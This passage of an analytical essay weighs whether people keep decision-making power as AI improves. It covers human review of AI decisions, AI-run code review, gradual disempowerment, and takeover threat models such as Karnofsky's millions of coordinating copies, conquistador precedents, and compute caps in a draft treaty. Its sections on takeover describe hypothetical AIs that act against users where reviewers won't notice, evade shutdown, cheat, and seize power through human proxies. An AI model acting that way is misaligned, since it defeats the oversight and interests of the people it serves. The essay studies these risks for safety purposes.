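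Some cases fall in between. A minister who picks one of three plans drafted by an AI makes a real choice but has no influence over which plans the AI left out. An AI can also change the decision-maker's mind, and in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments it moved opinions further than elite debaters did. A judge who accepts a good argument from an AI has used their own judgement, unless the AI could have persuaded them of the opposite just as easily.

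Whether people can reverse the displacement matters as much as whether it has happened. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as a loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's direction, with no realistic way to ever regain it. Depending on AI, or delegating to it for a time, doesn't meet that definition. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly describes humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset its goals. By that standard, a city that lets software run its traffic lights has given up very little control if it can replace the software next year.

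### When a human check still helps

Suppose an AI makes decisions and a person reviews each one. The AI errs with probability e. The reviewer corrects a share d of its errors but wrongly overrules a share f of its sound decisions. The error rate after review is:

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Review therefore reduces errors only if:

e·d > (1 − e)·f

The left side represents the errors the reviewer removes, and the right side represents the errors the reviewer adds. The table shows the result for a reviewer who corrects half the AI's errors and wrongly overrules 2% of its sound decisions.

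| AI's error rate | Errors removed (percentage points) | Errors added (percentage points) | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 1.6 | 11.6% |
| 10% | 5 | 1.8 | 6.8% |
| 5% | 2.5 | 1.9 | 4.4% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 2.0 | 2.0% |

The two effects balance when the AI's error rate is f/(d + f), or about 3.8%. Once the AI gets more than about 96% of these decisions right, this reviewer does more harm than good. An AI could reach that level at a routine task, and an employer would then have a reason to remove the reviewer even if the AI never improved again.

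A more careful reviewer remains useful for longer. A reviewer who corrects 80% of the AI's errors and wrongly overrules only 0.5% of its sound decisions still reduces the total number of errors until the AI's error rate falls to about 0.6%.

People can also review only some of the decisions. Suppose the AI makes 1,000 decisions, of which ten are wrong, and some method picks out 50 doubtful ones that include five of the errors. If the first reviewer checks only those 50, about 8.4 errors remain in total, compared with about 25 if the same person checks all 1,000. Selective review lets people contribute to decisions by an AI that is usually better than they are, but it makes them depend on whatever picks the doubtful cases. If another AI picks them, people can't correct the mistakes it doesn't flag.

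The calculation counts all errors equally, but some often do more harm than others. With an AI error rate of 1%, the first reviewer adds four errors for each one removed. Review would still be worthwhile if the errors it prevents do more than four times as much harm as those it causes. For rare disasters, the ratio of harm may be in the millions. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer's warning of an American missile attack was a false alarm. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human control was necessary to prevent a worldwide nuclear war, and asks whether military AI could allow disobedience like Petrov's.

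Review is also weaker if the reviewer and the AI make the same mistakes. A reviewer who learned from the same sources, or who relies on the AI's own explanation, will miss many of its errors. If d falls to 10% while f stays at 2%, review raises even a 10% error rate to 10.8%. Averages can hide this problem, because the reviewer may catch most of the trivial errors and none of the serious ones.

People also have reasons other than accuracy to involve a human. A defendant, for example, may want somebody to hear the case and answer for the sentence, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. The calculation also treats errors as accidental, but an AI whose aims differ from its user's might decide ordinary cases well and act against the user only where a reviewer was unlikely to notice. Its error rate in tests would then be a poor guide to whether it needed supervision.

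### Whether people know when to overrule

A person who makes worse decisions than an AI could still improve the AI's decisions by overruling it only when it is wrong, but experiments suggest that people often can't tell when it is. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output.

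The result of combining people with AI depended mainly on which was better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations.

One experiment in the collection shows both effects with an AI of the same accuracy:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
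|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

To get these results, people must have overruled at least 5% of the AI's correct answers about hotel reviews, even if they corrected none of its errors. With birds, they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Neither AI was close to perfect, and people made the hotel-review AI's results worse even though it was wrong more than a quarter of the time.

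Most of that evidence predates today's generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract results. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 results also included a test of the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations. Newer AI has therefore not removed the problem. However, the studies differ widely, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated work.

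Both analyses leave open some role for people. The 2024 analysis found modest evidence that people and AI together outperformed either alone at creating things such as text or images, though the gain could have been due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, people and AI did better together when they divided the work. Neither result shows that the division caused the improvement, but it would make sense, because a person who handles the part they are better at doesn't need to guess when the AI is wrong.

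Chess shows how temporary such an advantage can be. In 2005, two amateurs using ordinary computers won an online tournament in which grandmasters also used computers. The amateurs were good at choosing which program to trust and what to have it analyze. Programs have since become so much stronger that a human partner has little to add in a normal game. A grandmaster who can lose to the chess program Leela after starting a rook ahead is unlikely to know when its move is wrong.

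### More decisions than people can check

People who can judge an AI's work well may still run out of time. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set engineers the goal of using AI to double their output within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers there and 196,212 of their proposed code changes, from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average developer was submitting twice as many changes as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of changes as written by AI.

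The total number of changes had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5-fold. The company used AI reviewers to cover much of the difference.

| Share of code changes | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
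| Reviewed by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. Total changes also more than tripled, so the number of unreviewed changes grew roughly ninefold. People wrote more review comments than before, but they couldn't keep up with the volume of changes.

The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, and bug fixes didn't follow AI-written changes unusually often. Perhaps human review had never caught much, or AI review caught the same things. The damage may also take longer to appear, since He and colleagues didn't directly measure defects, outages or how hard the code would be to maintain. An approval without comment doesn't prove that the reviewer had stopped thinking, because some code is fine as written. The study covered only one company, which had unlimited budgets for AI tools.

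The evidence from open-source software is similar but less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in projects used in AI research, people reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI, while the typical rate for AI-written changes was 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared under a different method of weighting contributors. But among contributors classed as operators of AI fleets, the human review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made by people working with AI closed without any explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for the existing code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did.

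The software company used an AI reviewer because it had more changes than its human reviewers could handle, even though the AI wasn't better than its best engineers at everything. When human attention is scarce, an AI can therefore displace people even if it would look unimpressive in a direct contest with an expert.

### Gradual disempowerment

A single company can change its review process if it regrets it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that a whole society might not be able to. Their argument needs no sudden jump in AI's abilities and no AI that plots to take power. It runs as follows:

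1. Economies, cultures and states broadly serve human preferences, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
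5. The systems affect one another, so a problem in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift away from human interests, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps even to survive.

The argument rests mainly on the claim that states depend on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states have needed citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave rulers a reason to educate them and extend their rights. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and AI did most of the policing, every state might be in that position. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and a government with automated forces would lose that check.

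Oil states are a real but incomplete precedent. They still depend on human officials and soldiers, so they show what happens when one form of dependence on people weakens, not when all of them do. Some countries with large oil revenues, such as Norway, are stable democracies, so strong institutions can evidently survive at least a partial loss of dependence.

The claim that AI will replace human labour and thought rests largely on competition. A company that checks every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country may fear falling behind a rival. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the same process as a series of "small, apparently sensible decisions". Each saves time or money, so AI could replace people without anyone wanting that result.

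Resource limits could prevent this displacement. If AI stayed below human ability in management, for example, companies would gain nothing by giving it their hardest management decisions. Scarce computing power could also slow displacement, though less for the most valuable decisions. But a ceiling above human ability wouldn't prevent it. The argument by Kulveit and colleagues depends on AI being a better or cheaper substitute for people in most roles, and AI could be one without being far more intelligent than people.

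They distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the relative form, people stay rich while AI directs a growing share of the economy, writes most of what they read and drafts most of their laws. In the absolute form, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI outbids them for land, energy and materials. Many people might accept relative disempowerment, at least for a while. Absolute disempowerment would be a catastrophe, but much more would have to go wrong for it to happen.

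### Who would lose power

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by a reader who finds parts of the argument convincing, objects that somebody will own the AIs. If AI did all the work, its income would go to the owners, who could use other AIs to invest it. Governments could tax any income that AIs kept for themselves. People would remain the main customers for culture, so they could reject books or ideas that harmed them. It's also hard to see why presidents and heads of AI companies would let themselves lose control if honest AI advisers warned them it was happening.

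On this view, the more likely danger is that a few people gain enormous power while everyone else loses it. All humans could also lose power even though developers have learned to make AI do what they intend. The notes put the chance of this at about a tenth of the chance of extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI with the wrong aims, and present that figure as a guess.

The objection is strongest against the claim that everyone would lose, but it gives most people little comfort. If a few dozen people direct the AIs that run the economy and the state, human judgement still changes decisions, but only the judgement of those few people. A voter in that world could be as powerless as one in a world run by AI.

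Ownership also doesn't always bring control. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king doesn't decide how to spend the money. An owner whose AIs choose the investments, vote the shares and report the results could end up in a similar position. The comparison is imperfect because English kings noticed they were losing power, and they lost more of it through civil war and the threat of revolt than through quiet delegation.

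The notes also raise the more basic question of whether handing over decisions is bad. People are often selfish, prejudiced or incompetent. If an AI shared their goals and understood the consequences better, letting it decide might get them more of what they want. The review calculation supports this for individual decisions. A patient whose doctor no longer overrules a better diagnostic system is more likely to get the right treatment. Displacement becomes dangerous when people can't check whether the AI still shares their goals, or can't take the decision back if it doesn't.

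People may also act before it gets that far. Jedlička (2026), in *Why Do We Need Social Singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes the problem worse. He or she argues that people will interpret what is happening, organise, resist and fight over it, and that the expectation of powerful AI may itself cause major social conflict. There is good historical reason to expect resistance, but we can't infer from history who would win, and conflict could push governments to adopt military and police AI faster.

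Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They expect companies that profit from AI to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and governments to use AI to predict and suppress unrest. The disagreement is partly about timing. According to the notes, a gradual problem leaves time to understand and fix it, with AI's help. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (2026) argues that each time an institution bypasses people, it loses some of its ability to exercise human judgement. People might then keep their votes and offices but lack the expertise to challenge an AI's decision. Waiting is risky if skills fade faster than the harm becomes visible, but nobody has measured either rate for a whole society.

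### When people do the work and AI decides

AI could take over decisions from people even while robots are scarce. Forethought describes a stage at which AI can do nearly all mental work but robots can't yet replace human manual labor. People would still build houses and repair pipes, but AI would direct them. An inexperienced electrician might wear a camera and an earpiece and follow an AI's instructions at each step, while another AI decides which building needs wiring, orders the cable and schedules the job.

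Forethought roughly estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Better instructions might make each worker twice as productive, better-run organisations might triple output again, and people leaving office jobs might double the number of manual workers. The product is 12, which Forethought rounds down. All three factors are guesses, based partly on how far the best workers and companies outperform typical ones. Human bodies would eventually limit output, since even the best instructions can't make a person lift bricks ten times faster.

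Because of the limit on robots, nearly everyone in this economy could have a job, perhaps a well-paid one, but almost nobody would decide what to build or how. A worker might refuse an obviously dangerous instruction but would have little basis for questioning the plan.

It would, however, protect the influence people have because they are needed. Essential workers can strike, and essential soldiers can disobey. By Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning, this dependence gives companies and governments a reason to treat people well. So the scenario displaces people from ordinary decisions but leaves them collective power over larger ones, as long as machines can't do the physical work. How much power they keep depends on whether they can organise, which would be harder if they relied on their employers' AI for information.

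### Law, accountability and slow adoption

The best argument against displacement is that ability alone doesn't give anyone authority. Judges, ministers and company directors hold power because the law gives it to them, and other people can sue them, vote them out or dismiss them. An AI that understood tax policy better than every member of parliament still couldn't pass a budget. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal structure for holding AI agents liable, accepts that AIs may come to control much of the economy, but says people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

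Some laws already reserve decisions for people. The European Union's data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The EU's AI Act goes further for uses it classes as high-risk, such as hiring and some policing. Once those rules apply, people overseeing such a system must be able to override or stop it, and its design must help them stay aware of the danger of over-relying on it. For some uses of facial recognition, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

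Such laws can prevent the simplest form of displacement, in which no person is involved. They do less about the official with 72 seconds per case. A law that banned dismissing workers on an AI's decision alone would require a manager's involvement, but it couldn't ensure that the manager had the time, knowledge or courage to disagree. Accountability can even discourage managers from disagreeing, because one who wrongly overrules the AI may lose their job, while one who wrongly follows it has an excuse.

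Narayanan and Kapoor argue that displacement may also be slow because technologies spread only as fast as people and organisations can adapt to them, which often takes decades. Factories, for example, gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned them around many small motors instead of one central steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution and regulation to slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous.

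The software company's experience supports part of this. It was keen, well funded and in an industry that AI suits unusually well, yet it needed ten months to double its output. In its older code, the gain from adopting AI was only about 12% and might have been due to chance. But AI was reviewing more changes than people were within months of the announcement, so an organisation can hand over checking to AI before it gets most of the benefit.

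Slow adoption also limits only the speed of displacement. It gives people time to write laws, test systems and change course, which is very valuable if they use it, but it doesn't show that people will still be making the decisions once adoption is complete. In military use, they may not even have that time. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* warns that operations run by AI could become too complex for people to oversee, and suggests that each country might insist that its adversaries keep humans in control. Such an agreement would be useful, but each side would need a way to verify that the other's officers weren't just approving a machine's recommendations.

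The argument from voting has the same difficulty. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that once AI no longer depends on people, it gains nothing by trading with them. If institutions protect people at that point, that protection depends on whoever controls the AI. Voters can hold those controllers to account only if elections still change what the controllers do.

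Organisations can at least find out whether their own reviewers have influence. Some airports insert images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of real luggage to see whether screeners notice. A hospital, court or software company could similarly mix known errors and odd-looking but sound decisions into an AI's recommendations. The errors would measure d, the share of errors that reviewers correct, and the sound decisions would measure f, the share of good decisions that they spoil. An organisation that knew both numbers could tell where human review improves the result and where reviewers only sign off on what the AI recommends.

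## Whether a bounded AI could win a contest for power

In a contest for power, an AI pursues something that people don't want it to have, and they use whatever they control to stop it. People can also lose influence without such a contest, by handing over one decision after another. This section assumes that the AI's ability has already stopped rising at some ceiling. The argument from limits concerns only whether the AI could win, not the long-running dispute over whether anyone would build an AI with such aims.

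### What the AI would have to achieve

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the winning position a decisive strategic advantage, which an AI has if its technology and other strengths are enough for "complete world domination". The strength it needs depends on its opponents. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because the winner may have to withstand every later attack.

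The researcher Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, proposes a lower threshold than domination. He defines a major strategic advantage as one sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to society, meaning a risk of ten million deaths or more. An AI that killed fifty million people and then lost would have had such an advantage, even though it never dominated. Whoever commands a nuclear arsenal already has that much power without superhuman intelligence.

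Sotala also argues that an AI needs only the abilities that the contest requires, which he calls crucial capabilities. He suggests social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, and expects there are others. An AI could be superhuman at one of these and mediocre at everything else. The level of ability that would make it dangerous depends on the defences it meets, so that level can change even if the AI doesn't improve. To show that a ceiling protects people, one would have to show that it is below the dangerous level for every crucial capability, including any nobody has thought of yet.

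The AI might also act before it is likely to win. Sotala says that if several AIs could each take over given enough time, each has a reason to move before the others, even with a slim chance of success. A ceiling could add to this pressure, since an AI that has stopped improving gains little by waiting while its rivals get better. An AI that moved early would probably lose, but it could still do catastrophic damage.

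### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that AI could defeat humanity without being more intelligent than people. His argument, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers build an AI that can do more or less any intellectual work that a person can do remotely.
2. Training it takes vastly more compute than running it, so its developer can afford an enormous number of copies.
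3. The copies want to overthrow humanity and coordinate with each other to do so.
4. With human skills and numbers comparable to ours, they can obtain money, hardware and safety from being switched off.
5. They therefore end up with more resources than humanity and can defeat it.

For the second premise, Karnofsky supposes that the AI takes 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run:

10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP per second = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

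The compute that trained the AI could then run about 300 million copies for a year. That is over a hundred times the size of the American armed forces, reserves included, and around 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expects the number to grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more chips and could find ways to run on less compute.

The result depends heavily on how much compute it took to train the AI. A run of 10³⁰ FLOP is 2,000 times larger than Grok 4's, the largest publicly known. If a run of Grok 4's size had produced a human-level AI that needed the same compute to run each copy, the same calculation would give about 160,000 copies. A developer could also rent other people's chips. Epoch estimates that all the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once, which is much closer to Karnofsky's figure. But those chips have many owners,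 who will use them to run many different models.

Karnofsky openly assumes the third premise and sets aside why AIs would have such aims. *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that his argument depends heavily on this assumption. Securing territory, winning people over and building military strength all seem to need something like a central command that keeps an accurate picture of the world and adjusts its plans. The reply asks what it would take to maintain a picture as good as the American military's, and what alarms an AI would set off while learning to do it.

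The 300 million copies might not act together. Their shared training might give them the same aims, but agents working on the same problem don't always cooperate. In the experiment that Genewein and colleagues describe, some agents copied a way of cheating while others objected and organised a boycott. Karnofsky's conclusion therefore depends on coordination. If the copies did coordinate, human-level ability could be enough to win a contest for power.

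He gives short answers to three other objections. An AI has no body, but he thinks we would be right to worry about a huge population of skilled people on another planet who could attack us only through the internet. AIs owned by many different companies and governments might keep each other in check, but not if they sided with each other instead of with their owners. There would probably be warning signs, but revolutions have warning signs too, and people can still go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance of success.

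The balance-of-power answer is the most important because it also depends on the third premise. A reader of *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that if AIs about as good as humans exist for several years before much better ones, the later AIs will arrive in a very different world, where defenders could have millions of AI helpers. *The Problem* gives reasons to think that AI won't stay near the level of the best human scientists for long, which would make that period short. But if AI has a ceiling near human level, the period doesn't end, and the contest depends mostly on which side the AIs are loyal to, because the side with more of them has a lasting advantage.

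### Small forces that defeated empires

Karnofsky's AIs would win through numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) identifies three cases in which a small force won despite being outnumbered, all led by Iberians within about thirty years.

| Commander | Own force | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, 1519–1521 | about 500 men on landing | Aztec empire of several million people | took the capital, alongside 80,000 to 200,000 local allies |
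| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 men | the larger Inca empire, during a plague and a civil war | captured the emperor, then ruled through puppets |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506–1513 | usually about 1,000 men | trading powers of the Indian Ocean, some with more cannons | took and held strategic ports |

European technology helped, but Kokotajlo doubts that it explains everything. He thinks 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would not have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the invaders also needed their skill in strategy and diplomacy, which they had gained through earlier conquests. They knew whom to ally with and when they could get away with breaking a promise, while their opponents often misjudged them. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI might take over with a tiny share of the world's resources and only a moderate advantage in skill.

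The commentator Matthew Barnett and others replied that disease explained much of Cortés's and Pizarro's success. Smallpox spread through Mexico between Cortés's flight from the Aztec capital and his final assault on it, and the Inca empire already had a plague when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo at first accepted the criticism and limited his claim to times of chaos. He later withdrew the limit, saying that three long history books had confirmed his original claims, but he didn't explain how. Afonso succeeded without the help of plague, which supports Kokotajlo's case. But Afonso wanted only ports, and holding a port is a much smaller achievement than conquering an empire.

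Cortés's local allies weaken the comparison even more. By the last assault on the Aztec capital, he had about 1,000 Spaniards in an army of roughly 80,000 to 200,000. Most of the army came from peoples who resented Aztec rule and had their own reasons to fight. It is misleading to say that 500 men conquered an empire of millions, because a large part of that empire and its neighbours fought against the rest.

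Kokotajlo accepts that the allies were essential, but says the AI equivalent would be a war between two groups of people, one of them with AI advisers that gradually become its real rulers. The Spanish did something similar when they broke their treaties and took control of the allies who had won the war for them. An AI that relies on people in this way needs a divided society and people who think they can use it safely. Neither condition seems hard to imagine, but people can do something about both.

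Kokotajlo also has to show that he didn't pick only successful cases. He says he knew of two, predicted a third, and then found Afonso. But small forces also lost. Manco Inca, a puppet ruler who rebelled against the Spanish, wiped out four columns of their reinforcements. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into the interior of Florida, and four survived.

The three conquests count against one form of the argument from limits. The conquistadors won despite having no greater natural ability than their opponents, very little information and almost no supplies from home. But we can't use these cases to estimate how likely a takeover is.

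### Why intelligence may not be enough

Intelligence alone has rarely been enough to win power. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, observes that elephants don't rule over gnats, despite being smarter, and that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. She cites an estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn between $6,000 and $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence, an advantage that doesn't put them in charge. Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty also bring power. An AI might start with none of these, and Grace knows of no reason to think that greater intelligence would always make up for the lack of them.

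She also disputes the idea that humans dominate other species because each of us is clever. Like Chollet, she attributes this dominance mostly to what other people have discovered, built and organised. An AI slightly more intelligent than a person would therefore get a slightly larger share of what society offers, on whatever terms people allowed. It wouldn't suddenly have technology that nobody else had. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took around a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann.

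People can also refuse to give AI what it would need. They can decide whether it may own property, whether its earnings go to its owner, and how much weight to give its advice. If they distrust it, they may prefer to use people with simpler tools, even if that works slightly less well. Grace notes that an independent AI should be compared with a person who has the latest software, because people's abilities rise as their tools improve.

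Much of this applies to a few AIs of roughly human ability and weakens as their numbers grow. Grace accepts that AI would probably be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating. She also says the outcome probably depends on how much thinking the AIs do in total. They probably couldn't take over if all of them together were only slightly more capable than von Neumann, but they probably could if they matched a million human civilisations.

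Grace and Karnofsky therefore disagree less than they seem to, and their remaining difference depends largely on the supply of chips. The 160,000 copies from a run of Grok 4's size would make a workforce about as large as the Manhattan Project's. They might design a terrible weapon, but the society opposing them would be far larger. Three hundred million copies would form a society of their own. A limit on the number of copies can thus protect people from an AI of human ability, as long as the limit lasts and no crucial capability lets a small group win.

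Grace also compares AI with corporations. A large company can do things that no individual can, seeks power, and has goals that don't quite match the public's, yet governments mostly keep companies under control. If the argument for an AI takeover applied equally to companies, it would wrongly imply that they would take over too. One difference is that companies are made of people, who can leak documents, refuse orders or resign. Grace mentions this difference and replies that the argument for a takeover then has to include it. The strength of that argument would then depend largely on how much an AI would still need people.

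### Chips, electricity and maintenance

At present an AI needs people for nearly everything physical, including making chips, running power stations and replacing failed parts. Its human opponents could cut off its electricity, and if it defeated them so completely that nobody was left to do this work, it would stop running.

In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect an AI to use human computers, factories and laboratories for as long as it needs them, and to use them to build replacements. They argue that since humans built a technological civilisation from nothing, a superintelligence that started with our industry would find it easier.

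The argument that an AI could win a contest for power requires only that it be good enough to beat its opponents, not that it be unlimited. In his essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky accepts that there are upper bounds on how much any mind can learn from evidence. Each bit of information can rule out at most half of the possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. He thinks these bounds are very high. For example, twenty bits are enough in principle to pick one explanation out of a million equally likely ones.

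Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that the AI would need many copies of itself, but say that it could have them quickly. They estimate that about 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were running at any given time in August 2025, and expect that once an AI exists that could take over with a million copies, a million copies will soon exist. If the world's stock of chips keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, going from 200,000 to a million copies would take about 16 months. If the dangerous model needed ten times as much compute per copy as GPT-5, it would take more than three years. Better software would shorten both times, and a halt in chip production would lengthen them.

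Reliance on human industry restrains an AI that wants to survive, because until it has its own power supply and factories, a war that wrecked ours would destroy it too. Yudkowsky and Soares don't estimate how long an AI would take to become self-sufficient. Progress on robots has been slow, and the chip industry depends on thousands of specialised suppliers, so an AI only somewhat better than people could need many years.

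But an AI that needed people could still control them, as Pizarro controlled the Inca empire through a captive emperor while relying on the Incas to run it. Karnofsky expects people to have placed AIs throughout the economy by the time a conflict begins, perhaps in charge of robots and weapons, which would make switching them off slow and disruptive. And an AI that didn't care about its own survival would have no reason to hold back. Control over chips and electricity gives humans an advantage if they notice the danger, agree on it and can withstand the disruption of acting.

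### When a limit set by people would be enough

People can use that control before any contest starts, by limiting how much compute AI may use. Physics has no reason to place a ceiling below the dangerous level, but a government could choose to. A limit on compute would settle the question if it met four conditions:

- **It is low enough.** AI that stays within the limit must be unable to win, through ability or through numbers.
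- **It tightens as software improves.** Otherwise the same amount of compute produces more and more capable AI.
- **It covers total compute as well as each training run.** A cap on single runs doesn't stop anyone from running millions of copies, or from doing a great deal of research in small experiments.
- **It binds everyone who could exceed it.** One developer outside the limit may be enough.

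The limit has to be tightened quickly as software becomes more efficient. Suppose a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP per training run keeps AI just below the dangerous level today. If software becomes three times as efficient every year, the same ability needs only a ninth of the compute after two years, so the cap has to fall to 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The table repeats the calculation for the higher estimates of efficiency growth from Epoch and MIRI. The last column shows how long 16 Nvidia H100 chips, running at full speed, would need after those two years to match a training run that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today.

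| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cap needed after two years (FLOP) | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10²⁵ | 2 years |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 81 days |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10²³ | 20 days |
| 16-fold | 3.9 × 10²² | 3 days |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 5 hours |

At the lowest rate, threefold a year, a government would need to cut the cap by two-thirds every year. At the highest, a small and fairly cheap set of chips could do in an afternoon what had recently taken the same chips two years. The row for the highest rate is probably too pessimistic, because MIRI's estimates measure how fast others catch up. But even the lowest rate would soon make a fixed cap useless.

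### A draft agreement

The most detailed proposal for such a limit comes from MIRI's technical governance team. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Its main limits are these:

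| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | above 10²⁴ FLOP | banned |
| Further training of a model from before the treaty | above 10²³ FLOP | banned |
| Other training | above 10²² FLOP | needs approval and monitoring |
| Training | up to 10²² FLOP | free |
| Connected chips | more than 16 H100s or the equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025 | only in declared and monitored facilities |

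Scher and colleagues set the draft treaty's training cap low because nobody knows how much training would make an AI dangerous. DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of its time, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the cap, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but no one can reliably predict that before training it. So the treaty plausibly meets the first condition, at least for ability.

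To meet the second, it would let a technical body lower the caps as software improves and would ban research into better general-purpose AI. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research controversial and normally a bad idea, but argue that without them, efficiency gains of threefold a year would eventually make ordinary home computers dangerous, which nobody could or should monitor. A single invention can also bring years of progress at once. They cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

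Their threefold rate may be too low, judging by MIRI's own later estimates. If the ban on research failed, a training run at the cap could match DeepSeek-V3 after a year at the threefold rate, but in under five months at the 16-fold rate. The rules for changing the caps could also be a problem, because either the United States or China could block a lasting reduction. The technical body's director could lower the caps immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries approved it.

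The draft is weakest on the third condition. It would restrict training but let people keep running existing models, which would preserve most of the benefits of today's AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if nobody has yet trained an AI that could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research. After that, the coalition would also have to control how people run AI, which would be far more intrusive. Going by Anthropic's own account of how much of its research AI now does, AI may be getting close to automating much of AI research.

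As for the fourth condition, Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would need perhaps a couple of years. The coalition they propose would therefore restrict chip exports to countries outside it, impose sanctions, and disrupt a dangerous project if all else failed. They say the political will for this does not exist, and suggest building up to it in stages.

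### What laws and laboratories do now

Existing laws use compute thresholds to determine which developers have extra duties, not to cap what AI can do. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's law on frontier AI, passed in 2025, places duties on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer that meets these duties can train as large a model as it likes.

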